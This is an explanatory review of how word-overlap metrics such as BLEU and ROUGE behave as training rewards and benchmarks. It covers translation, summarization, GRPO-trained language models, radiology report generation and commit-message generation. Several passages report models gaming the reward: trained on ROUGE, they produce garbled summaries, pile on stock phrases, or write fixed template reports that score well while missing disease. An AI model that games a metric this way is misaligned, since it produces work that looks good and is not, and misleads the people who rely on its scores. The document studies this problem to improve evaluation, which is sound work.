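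Google's experiment was an early large-scale test of training on the score. Because BLEU is poorly suited to single sentences, the team used a variant called GLEU, which pools matching runs of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision and recall. They trained English-to-French models on likelihood, then continued training on a mixture of likelihood and GLEU. For a combination of eight models, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16. Raters fluent in both languages then scored 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations averaged 4.82.

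The Google team offered three possible explanations: 500 sentences may have been too few, the BLEU gain may have been too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match human judgments of quality. They left reinforcement learning out of their later experiments on Google's own translation data because they doubted it improved anything except BLEU.

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) reports a clearer conflict when ROUGE-L is the reward for summaries of news articles. For 100 of the articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for how well it captured the important points.

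| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores had the lowest human ratings. It summarized an article about Jenson Button, a racing driver whose car failed before the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. In the summary, Button finishes ahead of a rival in the race he missed, and the text breaks down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." This summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the likelihood model's summary of the same article scored 42. The model's usual fault was broken sentences, not stock phrases, but the result resembles the garbled heart sentence because probable words raise the score whether or not they form a true statement. Adding likelihood back into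 the training restored readability and lowered the ROUGE-1 score by about one point.

*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that ROUGE's faults probably get worse when it is used as both the training reward and the evaluation metric. A model that has learned to exploit ROUGE will score higher on it, so only another kind of evaluation can reveal the problem.

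### Conflicting results in 2025

Two studies from 2025 applied overlap rewards to modern language models and came to nearly opposite conclusions. Both used an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward *r<sub>i</sub>* with the group's:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive *A<sub>i</sub>* become more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

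Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared ROUGE-L and PrefBERT as rewards for training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that call for long answers. PrefBERT is a small neural model they had trained on 19,000 examples to predict how people would rate an answer against a reference. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers rated answers to a sample of 150 prompts without seeing which model had written each one.

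| Training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Human ratings of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 37.8% |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 3.37 | 3.31 | 41.7% |
| PrefBERT as reward | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51.0% |
| Imitating the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 13.4% |

GPT-4 rated the model lower after training on ROUGE-L than before it. The human averages are less reliable, because the model trained on PrefBERT has an overall rating of 3.36 but scored between 3.5 and 3.6 on each of the three question sets, and an average can't be lower than every score in it. Weighting the three sets equally gives 3.55 for PrefBERT, 3.20 for ROUGE-L and 3.27 for the starting model, so PrefBERT's advantage may be larger than the table suggests, and training on ROUGE-L may not have helped.

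The raters found the ROUGE-L model generic and sometimes repetitive. Asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, it tended to give a stock definition of each one instead. About 8.6% of its word pairs were repeats, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. The ROUGE-L reward itself rose by only 0.05 during training, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it may have given the model too little to learn from. (A larger learned reward model had a different fault: it favoured length, and the model trained on it wrote 710 words per answer.)

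Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found that BLEU can work well as a reward. They first tested it on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, using references written by other language models. With five references per prompt, the user's choice had the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of cases, compared with 65.1% agreement for always picking the longer answer. A 27-billion-parameter reward model agreed with users 75.6% of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 77.6% according to its detailed results. BLEU's agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references, falling to 60.9% with a single reference from a very small model.

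They then trained three models on 5,000 prompts, with rewards from either BLEU against one reference or a learned reward model. The figures are averages over four benchmarks where a GPT model grades the answers.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitating the references | BLEU reward | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
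| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Random rewards brought the larger Qwen model only to 35.3 and made the smaller one worse, so the gains came from BLEU. Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer as good or better in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. In an automatic check of factual claims, the BLEU-trained model came out ahead on two sets of questions and level with the reward-model version on the third. The check did not test whether the answers addressed the question.

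The trained models did use stock phrases. After BLEU training, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!". Matching the references cannot explain this, because the word occurs in fewer than 1% of them. The version trained with the learned reward model also used a stock opening, beginning 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think it more likely that GRPO amplified a slight preference already present in Qwen.

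### Why the results differ

The references probably account for much of the difference. In the PrefBERT experiments, the starting model had already learned to follow instructions, while many of the references were casual answers from Reddit or the output of an older model. Training the model to imitate them lowered its GPT-4 rating from 3.59 to 2.59, so rewarding it for resembling them was likely to make it worse too. In *BLEUBERI*, the models had little or no training to follow instructions, and imitating the references improved all three models. But weak references cannot fully explain the difference, because training with PrefBERT as the reward improved the model even though PrefBERT used the same references as ROUGE-L.

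The choice of BLEU over ROUGE-L probably mattered less. Chang and colleagues found that the two agreed with human judgments about equally often, and that a reward combining BLEU and ROUGE worked about as well as BLEU alone. A reward that compares meanings isn't always better either. In *Rewarding Semantic Similarity under Optimized Alignments for AMR-to-Text Generation*, Jin and Gildea trained a model to turn diagrams of a sentence's meaning into text. One of the rewards they tried was BERTScore, which compares words by vectors from a neural model instead of by spelling. It led to lower scores than a BLEU reward on both BLEU (36.1 against 37.1) and the neural metric BLEURT (55.5 against 56.1). Jin and Gildea suspect that BERTScore gave credit for repeated words, which BLEU's clipping prevents. When they allowed each word to match only once, BLEU rose to 37.7 and BLEURT to 57.0.

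BLEU also suits general instructions because the references for different prompts share few phrases. No fixed text would score well on all of them, and the words that match tend to be content. For a prompt asking for the world population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English, the answer with the higher BLEU score matched the reference on the two language headings and the figure of 6.1 billion. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

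GRPO removes part of the template problem. Subtracting the group's average reward cancels the credit for stock words that every answer to a prompt contains, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the gap between right and wrong answers. In the heart example, rewards of 1 and 0.6 give the same values of *A<sub>i</sub>* as rewards of 1 and 0. The base-rate problem remains, because when the image is uninformative, "normal" still earns the higher reward for 70% of patients. The paraphrase problem also remains, because a correct answer in unusual words scores below the group's average.

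This may help explain why an overlap reward worked in radiology, where stock phrases are very common. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a chest X-ray model with several rewards, including GLEU. They ran CheXbert, a program that identifies 14 kinds of finding, on the generated and reference reports and measured how well the results agreed. The GLEU reward raised agreement from 49.0 to 56.0 over all findings together, and from 30.5 to 35.1 when rare findings counted as much as common ones. Merely learning to write "normal" more often would probably not have raised the second figure.

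RadGraph-F1, which compares the findings in two reports and the relations between those findings, seemed a more clinical reward but did worse. With it, the average report shrank from 207 characters to 93, and agreement over all findings fell to 34.1. These are all automatic measures, and no radiologists rated the reports, but the results are evidence that an overlap reward can improve the content of formulaic texts if the model can already interpret the images when training on the reward begins.

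Some newer rewards give credit for the template directly. *DobicVLM* (2026) trains a chest X-ray model with a maximum reward of 1. The four standard section headings earn 0.30, mentioning every anatomical term on a checklist earns another 0.30, and an acceptable length earns 0.05. The other 0.35 depends on ROUGE-L for the impression, the report's concluding section. A fixed text of acceptable length with all the headings and terms would earn 0.65 for any X-ray, even if what it said about the anatomy was wrong. Once all the reports in a group have these features, GRPO cancels that credit, and word overlap in the impression is the only part of the reward that depends on what the X-ray showed.

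Another approach combines overlap with a measure of factual accuracy. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) trains models to predict what they will observe after an action, and its usual reward gives equal weight to BLEU and a score for correct facts. The same combined score is also used for evaluation, so readers need to see the two scores separately to tell whether a higher result means more accurate predictions or only wording closer to the reference.

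## Reference texts that are mostly boilerplate: radiology reports

A radiologist reading a chest X-ray usually checks the heart, the lungs, the space around the lungs and the bones, and writes something about each, even if nothing is wrong. Most sentences therefore report that something is normal, and radiologists tend to word them the same way every time, such as "the lungs are clear" or "no pneumothorax or pleural effusion" (no air or fluid between the lung and the chest wall). *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics* (Pino, Parra and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 76% of sentences in IU X-ray, a public collection of nearly 4,000 reports from Indiana University, describe no abnormality.

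Kale, Bhattacharyya and Jadhav (2023) point out in *Replace and Report* that a radiology report counts as abnormal if a single organ is abnormal, and that the rest of the report still consists mainly of normal sentences.

Suppose 76% of a reference's words are template. A generated text that contains the whole template and none of the content words has a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.76. This is higher than the recall of about 0.75 for a text with all the content words and two-thirds of the template.

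### A fixed report for every patient

Pino and colleagues tested this with a constant baseline. They built one report from common sentences describing no abnormality, returned it for every X-ray in the test set, and compared its scores with those of published systems and of neural networks they had trained.

| System | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best published system | 0.310 | 0.380 | – | – |
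| Fixed normal report | 0.289 | 0.357 | 0.915 | 0.500 |
| Neural network with attention to the image | 0.211 | 0.314 | 0.918 | 0.508 |
| Random report from the training set | 0.188 | 0.264 | 0.894 | 0.508 |
| TieNet, a published system | 0.182 | 0.311 | 0.902 | – |

The BLEU column averages four scores, which use runs of up to one, two, three and four words. The usual four-word version gives 0.165 for the fixed report and 0.189 for the best published system. For accuracy and AUC, a program called the CheXpert labeler recorded which of 14 conditions each report mentioned as present. AUC is the probability that a system ranks a patient with a disease above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The fixed report scores exactly 0.5 because it is the same for every patient. The neural network reached only 0.508, even though it had the image.

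The scores for the published systems come from earlier papers, possibly with different test patients, so small differences between them and the baseline mean little. Such differences in test data less easily explain how well some very crude methods did. The 50 most common words in random order had a single-word BLEU score of 0.375, compared with 0.330 for TieNet.

One X-ray in the paper shows how the fixed report gets its score:

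| Radiologist's report | Fixed report |
|---|---|
| The cardiac silhouette is enlarged. | The cardiac silhouette is normal in size and configuration. |
| The lungs are hyperexpanded with flattening of the bilateral hemidiaphragms. | The lungs are clear. |
| No pneumothorax or pleural effusion. | No pneumothorax or pleural effusion. |

The patient has an enlarged heart and overinflated lungs, which can be a sign of emphysema. The fixed report is wrong about both but still has an averaged BLEU score of 0.56 and a ROUGE-L of 0.68. If full stops count as words, 15 of its 21 words match the reference, and its ordinary four-word BLEU score is 0.46. A terse but correct report, such as "Heart enlarged. Lungs hyperinflated, diaphragms flattened. No effusion or pneumothorax.", would have a BLEU score of 0 and a ROUGE-L of 0.38.

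CIDEr, a captioning metric that gives rare phrases more weight, did separate some systems from the baseline. Two published systems scored 1.49 and 1.34, while the baseline's fixed report scored 0.29. But their accuracies were 0.916 and 0.902, about the same as the baseline's, so it isn't clear that the rarer phrases were correct.

### Writing without the image

A year earlier, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, had trained a language model on reports alone and used it to write new ones without any X-ray. On MIMIC-CXR, a much larger collection from a Boston hospital, this text-only model had a ROUGE-L score of 0.272. Models that generated text from the image scored between 0.284 and 0.307, and copying the report of the most similar X-ray scored only 0.244. Four-word BLEU separated the text-only model from the image-based models better, with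 scores of 0.074 for the former and 0.093 to 0.104 for the latter.

Liu and colleagues then compared two rewards for reinforcement learning, CIDEr and agreement between the CheXpert labels of the generated and reference reports. The CIDEr model had the best scores on every text metric, but its clinical accuracy was 0.834, hardly above the 0.828 from declaring every patient free of disease. The model trained on the labels reached 0.868, with a lower ROUGE-L than any of the other models that generated text from images. In the paper's example of how text metrics go wrong, the reference reads "no pleural effusion", and "mild pleural effusion" scores better than unrelated text or no text at all because two of its three words match.

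Here too, a model can have high accuracy while missing most positive labels, because only 16.7% of the disease labels in MIMIC-CXR are positive. The label-trained model had the highest accuracy, but its recall over the 14 labels was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the CIDEr model. Liu and colleagues attribute this result to their choice of reward. A co-author who had practised medicine also read a sample of reports from TieNet and from the model trained on both rewards, and concluded that neither could describe most findings well.

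Many later studies report clinical F1 instead. A program extracts the findings from the generated report and the reference. F1 combines precision, the share of generated findings that are also in the reference, with recall, the share of reference findings that the generated report includes. Correctly leaving out a disease does not raise the score, so a report with no abnormal findings has an F1 of zero. Macro F1 averages the scores for each kind of finding, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

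### Adding the same boilerplate to both texts

Kale and colleagues provide what is almost a controlled test of how much boilerplate contributes to the score. Their system generates sentences only about what is abnormal. It then inserts them into a template of 23 normal sentences, replacing the ones they contradict. To score the full reports, they built the references in the same way, inserting the radiologist's abnormal sentences into the same template. They also scored the abnormal sentences alone. On MIMIC-CXR the results were:

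| Text compared | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal sentences only | 0.163 | 0.348 | 0.765 |
| Full report, template included | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.606 |

The system had no more information about the patients in the second row than in the first. Clinical F1 fell, but BLEU rose almost fivefold because the generated and reference reports now contained the same normal sentences. The other systems in the paper's comparison had BLEU scores of at most 0.147 on this dataset, but they were scored against the reports radiologists actually wrote, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

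The system does seem to have been better than at least one earlier model, CDGPT2. A medical expert working with the team reviewed 500 of the system's IU X-ray reports and judged 78% accurate, against 62% for CDGPT2. For abnormal cases, the figures were 63% and 37%. These improvements are substantial, but much smaller than the difference in BLEU, which was 0.627 to 0.111.

### Template collapse in CT reports

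CT scans make the problem worse. A small nodule occupies very few of the millions of data points in a scan, and researchers have far fewer CT reports than X-ray reports to train on. A model that cannot find the nodule can still lower its training loss by learning the normal sentences. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) call the result template collapse, meaning fluent reports that are nearly the same for every patient and omit what is specific to each.

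The researchers tested four published systems and one of their own, CLarGen, on CT-RATE, a collection of 25,678 chest CT studies with reports. To calculate clinical F1, they used a program based on a language model called RadBERT to look for 18 kinds of finding in each report. They also measured recall separately for the rarest quarter of these findings and counted how often each system returned an identical report.

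Another measure was the variety of a system's phrasing. If *p*(*g*) is the share of all word pairs in its output that are the pair *g*, the effective number of word pairs is

$$N = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_g p(g)\log_2 p(g)$$

A system that used 300 word pairs equally often would have an *N* of 300. If a few pairs dominate, *N* is small even when hundreds of others occur once or twice.

| System | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Clinical F1 | Recall of rare findings | Effective word pairs | Share of scans given the most frequent report |
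|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMF | 0.388 | 0.269 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 271 | 20.8% |
| CT-CHAT | 0.382 | 0.277 | 0.189 | 0.035 | 392 | 28.9% |
| HULU-Med | 0.340 | 0.239 | 0.194 | 0.058 | 1,393 | 0.7% |
| CLarGen | 0.298 | 0.208 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 1,826 | 1.8% |
| Reg2RG | 0.245 | 0.275 | 0.185 | 0.088 | 528 | 0.3% |
| Radiologists | – | – | – | – | 2,402 | 0.8% |

SAMF has the highest ROUGE-L and the lowest clinical F1. Six different reports made up 80% of its output. CT-CHAT returned the same report of a normal chest for 452 of 1,564 scans. Radiologists had reported a pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) in 112 of the scans. SAMF and Reg2RG never mentioned it, CT-CHAT mentioned it for one patient, and CLarGen mentioned it for about 80.

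Models can also miss rare findings without producing identical reports. More than 99% of HULU-Med's reports were distinct, but it still missed 94% of the rare findings. A check for duplicates would have flagged SAMF and CT-CHAT but not HULU-Med or Reg2RG.

CLarGen separates finding the disease from writing about it. A classifier first estimates which of the 18 findings are present. A search then retrieves five reports from scans that look similar and have the same likely findings, and MedGemma-27B, a medical language model, writes the new report from the list and the examples. The team did not train MedGemma on the dataset's reports, to keep it from learning the normal template. They also tried giving the language model different inputs:

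| Input to the language model | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of predicted findings | 0.120 | 0.002 | 0.408 |
| Image | 0.385 | 0.329 | 0.294 |
| Example reports | 0.324 | 0.190 | 0.417 |
| List and example reports | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.497 |

With only the list, the model got more of the findings right than the image version did, and its BLEU score was practically zero. Adding example reports raised BLEU to 0.210, a hundredfold increase, while clinical F1 rose by about a fifth. Most of the BLEU score in this experiment therefore reflects whether the model had seen how these radiologists write. (The image version differs in training as well as input, because the team fine-tuned it on the dataset's reports, so the table does not isolate the effect of the image.)

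Overlap and accuracy sometimes moved in the same direction. Replacing MedGemma with a smaller general-purpose model lowered BLEU from 0.208 to 0.181 and clinical F1 from 0.486 to 0.472.

The team that built CLarGen made this comparison, and the measure they chose suits their system because its classifier learns to predict the same 18 findings that clinical F1 counts. F1 also gives no credit for a finding's location or size. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues repeated the extraction with three other language models, and CLarGen's F1 stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 while CT-CHAT's was between 0.17 and 0.22. The gap therefore does not depend on RadBERT, but every extraction covered the same 18 findings.

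CLarGen also reports too many findings. In a further test, it mentioned an average of 5.25 per scan, while the references had 3.43. In the main comparison, more than half of the findings it reported were not in the reference. Its precision was 0.405, lower than CT-CHAT's 0.493, but its F1 was much higher because it found much more of the disease.

The team also correlated each text metric with clinical F1 across the five systems and found −0.32 for ROUGE-L and −0.78 for BLEU-4. Five systems are too few to establish a general negative relationship, particularly since one, the team's own, has by far the highest F1. Individual cases such as SAMF are better evidence.

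### The same model with different output rules

Template collapse can also depend on how a program chooses words from a model's probabilities. In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 60,000 chest X-ray examples and generated reports for 2,000 patients under six rules for choosing words. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word. Beam search follows several partial texts at once and returns the most probable text it finds. Sampling draws words at random according to their probabilities, and a higher temperature makes improbable words more likely.

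| Output rule | ROUGE-L | Different reports | Associations lost | New associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.29 | 0.3% | 32 | 0 |
| Beam search | 0.30 | 0.5% | 35 | 3 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.3 | 0.26 | 36.3% | 17 | 41 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 0.19 | 97.1% | 4 | 45 |

A team that picked the output rule with the highest ROUGE-L would choose beam search and get about ten different reports for 2,000 patients. Greedy decoding and beam search used only 22 to 38 different terms, about 5% of the radiologists' vocabulary. The model's weights are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the output rule. The expected-score argument predicts this effect, since the most probable text is also a safe choice for scoring well on word overlap.

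The last two columns concern words that radiologists use more often for one sex. For each word *w*, Parikh and colleagues compared its share of the words in women's reports, *p<sub>F</sub>*(*w*), with its share in men's:

$$s(w) = \log \frac{p_F(w)}{p_M(w)}$$

They calculated this for the references and for the generated reports and tested whether the two values differed by more than chance. "Mastectomy" was strongly associated with women in the references, but the association disappeared under greedy decoding and beam search. Sampling brought most such words back but also introduced associations that were not in the references, such as one between pneumothorax and men, although radiologists mentioned pneumothorax about equally for both sexes.

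More varied reports are not necessarily more accurate. RaTEScore, an automatic metric that compares medical terms, fell from 0.55 under greedy decoding to 0.48 at temperature 0.7. No clinician had yet checked whether the patients' reports needed the lost words.

### How models compare with a normal template

In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) used the constant baseline from 2020 in a much larger comparison. They built a normal template for each dataset from its training reports and used it as the report for every test patient. This was easy for CT-RATE, because 955 of its 2,198 normal training reports fell into a single cluster of similarly worded texts. They then tested 13 CT models on four datasets, in 41 combinations of model and dataset.

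Their own measure, RadMatch, counts errors. A language model lists the findings in the reference and the candidate, pairs those that concern the same thing, and grades the differences. The score is the number of clinically significant errors per report:

$$\text{errors} = \text{findings missed or contradicted} + \text{unsupported claims}$$

In tests, the metric agreed more closely with radiologists' error counts than earlier published metrics did. The next table shows how the normal template ranked among all the methods on each dataset.

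| Measure | Merlin-CT | AMOS-MM | CT-RATE | CTRG-Chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 4 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 11 |
| BLEU-4 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 11 |
| Clinical F1 | – | – | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Recall of significant findings | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Fewest significant errors | 1 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 11 |

On three of the four datasets, ROUGE-L ranks a template report written without the scan first or second, while clinical F1 ranks it last wherever the team computed it. GREEN, a newer metric that uses a language model, ranks the template first on the same three datasets. The ROUGE-L gap is widest on CTRG-Chest, where the template scores 0.518 and the best model scores 0.184. The template used that dataset's usual wording, which the models lacked because none of them had trained on it.

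The clearest misranking is on CT-RATE. The model NV-Reason-CT made the fewest significant errors there, 1.67 per report compared with the template's 2.11, and recovered 38% of the significant findings compared with the template's 12%. But its ROUGE-L was 0.250, eighth of the 12 methods, while the template's was 0.448.

The bottom row of the table complicates the case against BLEU and ROUGE, because in 38 of the 41 combinations the model made significantly more errors than the template. Only NV-Reason-CT and nnFoundationViT made fewer, both on CT-RATE. The template omits nearly all findings but includes almost no unsupported ones, whereas most of the models report more unsupported findings than real ones. On Merlin-CT, nnFoundationViT missed 4.07 significant findings per report, 1.27 fewer than the template's 5.34, but it also made 1.31 unsupported claims, which cancelled the gain. The other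 models on that dataset did worse.

Some of these claims are also stock phrases, but they describe abnormal findings. The Merlin model reported a hysterectomy in 84% of the Merlin-CT studies, and in 86% of those where the radiologist had described a prostate. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, for 57% of the CT-RATE patients who had it according to the reference and for 49% of the others. The CT-CHAT figures are hard to reconcile with those of Maye-Lasserre and colleagues, whose copy of the model mostly described normal chests. The two teams may have used different prompts or versions, and neither paper discusses the discrepancy.

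The template's high rank is therefore partly deserved. It makes fewer total errors than most of these CT models, so a text metric that ranks it near the top is roughly right if the aim is to avoid errors of every kind. Overlap scores may also fall when a model invents findings, since an unsupported abnormal sentence often replaces a normal one that the reference contains. But an empty report would make almost as few errors as the template (5.40 compared with 5.34 on Merlin-CT). The template is nearly useless for finding disease, so its high rank is wrong for that purpose.

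An unsupported claim may not be an error, because the radiologist may have left something true out of the reference report. Corbière and colleagues calculated that on Merlin-CT the best model would match the template if just 3% of its unsupported claims did not count as errors. On CTRG-Chest and AMOS-MM, the share would have to be 43% and 69%, so incomplete references are unlikely to explain the gap there.

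Chest X-ray models have improved further since 2020. On MIMIC-CXR, three models made fewer errors than the template. The best, CheXagent-2, made 2.08 errors per report, against the template's 2.53. These three models also had the highest ROUGE-L scores, while the template ranked seventh of 11. Overlap and accuracy can evidently agree when models both use the dataset's wording and draw some information from the image. This is consistent with the success of an overlap reward in the experiments by Gundersen and colleagues. On IU X-ray, however, no model was significantly better than the template. Most patients in that dataset are healthy, and the template makes only 0.38 significant errors per report, so models have little room to do better.

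### Which quality to measure

In the CT results, whether a model beats a fixed text can depend on how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed disease. Corbière and colleagues multiplied unsupported claims by a weight *w*. Of the 41 combinations, two beat the template with *w* at 1, seven at 0.5, and thirteen at 0.25. A hospital that wants drafts for a radiologist to correct might choose a low weight if deleting a wrong sentence is easier than noticing a missing one. Liu and colleagues suggest recall for screening and precision for intensive care, where doctors order an X-ray because they already suspect something. BLEU and ROUGE have no setting for this trade-off, and clinical F1 fixes it by weighting precision and recall equally.

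Sentences about normal findings can matter as well. If a doctor orders a scan because a patient might have a blood clot in the lung, "no pulmonary embolism" is the most important sentence in the report, though its wording is pure template. *RadMatch* treats its omission as a critical error. Clinical F1 usually covers only findings that are present, so *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) adds a second F1 for negative statements. The paper also removes from the references any content that cannot be inferred from the image and the reason for the scan. For example, one MIMIC-CXR report records a telephone call to a doctor and an improvement since an earlier scan. A model that has only the new image can match such sentences only by guessing.

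Researchers who design clinical metrics broadly agree with *CTest-Metric* (2026) that scores should change with small, critical differences in fact but not with writing style. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns similar requirements into pairs of sentences that differ by either a dangerous change or a harmless one. One dangerous change replaces "left-sided" with "right" in "multiple chronic appearing left-sided rib fractures". A harmless one rewords "new left retrocardiac opacity" as "new opacity behind the heart on the left side". ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.83 for the wrong side and 0.46 for the harmless rewording. ROUGE-1 also cannot distinguish dangerous from harmless changes in measurements. Increasing a mass from 3 to 8 cm changes one word, and so does moving a breathing tube from 1 cm to 0.9 cm away from the point where the windpipe divides.

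The severity of an error is partly a matter of opinion. When pairs of radiologists marked the errors in 300 CT reports for Corbière and colleagues, their error counts agreed fairly well (Kendall's tau of 0.69), but their counts of clinically significant errors had a tau of only 0.40. A team that wants to measure significant errors therefore has to decide which errors are significant before it can check whether any metric detects them.

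## High scores without reading the input: commit messages and code comments

When programmers change shared code, they save the change as a "commit" with a short message describing it. Colleagues later read the message to find out what changed and why. The version-control program Git can display the change itself as a diff, a list of lines that marks added lines with a plus, deleted lines with a minus and unchanged lines with a space. Many programmers write their messages carelessly or leave them empty, so researchers have built systems that generate messages from the diff. They usually score the output with BLEU, using the programmer's own message as the only reference.

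One diff from the Java project HikariCP changed a version number from "1.3.8-SNAPSHOT" to "1.3.8". The programmer's message was "prepare release HikariCP - 1.3.8", and an early neural model generated "Prepare release HikariCP - 1.3.9". Messages for earlier releases had the same form, so a program trained on them could predict everything except the version number without reading the diff. The model got that number wrong, although the correct one is on the changed line. This dataset counts numbers and punctuation marks as words, so eight of the nine words match if capitals are ignored, and BLEU is 0.86. BLEU does not use the diff, so it gives a phrase the same credit whether the model derived it from the change or learned it from the project's other messages.

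### Copying an old message

The HikariCP example comes from *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2018), which investigated why a model published by another team the year before had done so well. The model treated the diff as a foreign language and the message as its translation, and it had a BLEU score of 31.92 out of 100. The team that built it had collected two million commits from popular Java projects but kept only 32,000, all with short diffs and messages that began with a verb and its object, such as "delete a method". This selection had already made the reference messages more uniform.

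Two raters read 200 of the model's messages and judged 71 good. For 70 of the 71, they found a nearly identical message in the training data, attached to a similar diff. Many reference messages also had little content. About 13% of the messages in the dataset came from a bot that wrote "ignore update" and a file name, and another 3% were trivial notes such as "update changelog". When Liu and colleagues removed these messages and retrained the model, its BLEU score fell to 14.19.

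The n-gram precisions suggest that the original score was high because the model reproduced many references almost in full. Before the cleaning, 38.1% of single words and 29.7% of four-word runs in its output matched the references. Long runs can match nearly as often as single words only with such copying. After the cleaning, the figures were 24.8% and 9.9%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the fall might come from training on a sixth less data, but a later experiment makes this unlikely. In *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained the same model on the uncleaned data and tested it separately on the two groups of messages, using a smoothed version of BLEU. It scored 94.4 on the bot and trivial messages and 19.1 on the others. The bot and trivial messages were 16% of the test set but contributed about half of the overall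 score of 31.1. Training on the cleaned data raised the score on the other messages to 21.6, so the smaller training set had not made the model worse at them.

Since nearly all the good messages resembled old ones, Liu and colleagues built NNGen, a program that only copies old messages. It compares the word counts of a new diff with those of every diff in the training set and finds the five most similar. It then selects the one with the highest BLEU score against the new diff and returns its message unchanged. NNGen scored 38.55 on the original data, 21% more than the neural model. On the cleaned data, it scored 16.42, compared with 14.19 for the neural model. NNGen took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the neural model needed 38 hours of training on a graphics card.

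NNGen uses the diff only to look up an old message, so it cannot mention anything new about the change. Even so, six doctoral students who rated both systems' messages for 200 commits found NNGen's slightly closer in meaning to the references, averaging 1.46 against 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 4. BLEU had therefore ranked the two systems correctly. However, more than half of each system's messages were of low quality, so NNGen's lead mostly shows how weak the neural model was. Copying also depends on repetition in the data. Tao and colleagues found that 29% of the messages in the uncleaned test set also occurred in the training set. On another dataset, without the duplicates, NNGen's smoothed BLEU score was 9.1, compared with 34.7 on the uncleaned data.

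### Four stock patterns

*Revisiting Learning-based Commit Message Generation* (Dong, Lou and colleagues, 2023) examined the wording of messages from five neural models, including the one that Liu and colleagues had studied. The researchers trained all five on 90,661 Java commits. They used a program to find word sequences that recurred often in the models' output, then merged the 28 it found into four patterns. In the table, square brackets mark optional words.

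| Pattern | Programmers' messages | Models' messages |
|---|---|---|
| "Add [missing] … [for/to …]" | 15.4% | 19.1–22.8% |
| "Remove unused/unnecessary …" | 3.3% | 9.4–13.8% |
| "Fix … [in/when …]" | 23.9% | 47.0–56.5% |
| "Don't/do not … [if …]" | 4.1% | 3.0–6.2% |
| Any of the four | 46.6% | 85.6–90.0% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the patterns came from the models' messages, not the programmers'. But the models wrote about as many pattern messages for commits in their training data, where they had already seen the programmer's message. One would expect this of systems that output the most probable text.

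One commit trimmed the blank spaces from a script before compiling it, and the programmer's message described that change. All five models instead wrote vague messages beginning with "Fix".

BLEU was about twice as high when the programmer's message followed one of the patterns. FIRA, the best of the five models, scored 23.57 on those commits and 12.17 on the rest, and the other models had similar gaps. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models are better at writing pattern messages. Another likely reason for the gap is that a model writing "Fix … in …" half the time gets credit for those words whenever the programmer used them too, even if it names the wrong bug. BLEU scores alone cannot separate these explanations.

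Stock wording did not improve BLEU scores when the programmer had written something else. Dong and colleagues discarded generated messages that scored below a BLEU threshold, which they gradually raised. The share of pattern messages among those that remained fell at first, then rose at higher thresholds. Of the messages discarded while the share was falling, 45% fitted a pattern when the programmer's message did not, and only 3% did not fit a pattern when the programmer's message did. Models that produced more pattern messages did not necessarily score higher either, since FIRA had the highest BLEU score and the smallest share of pattern messages.

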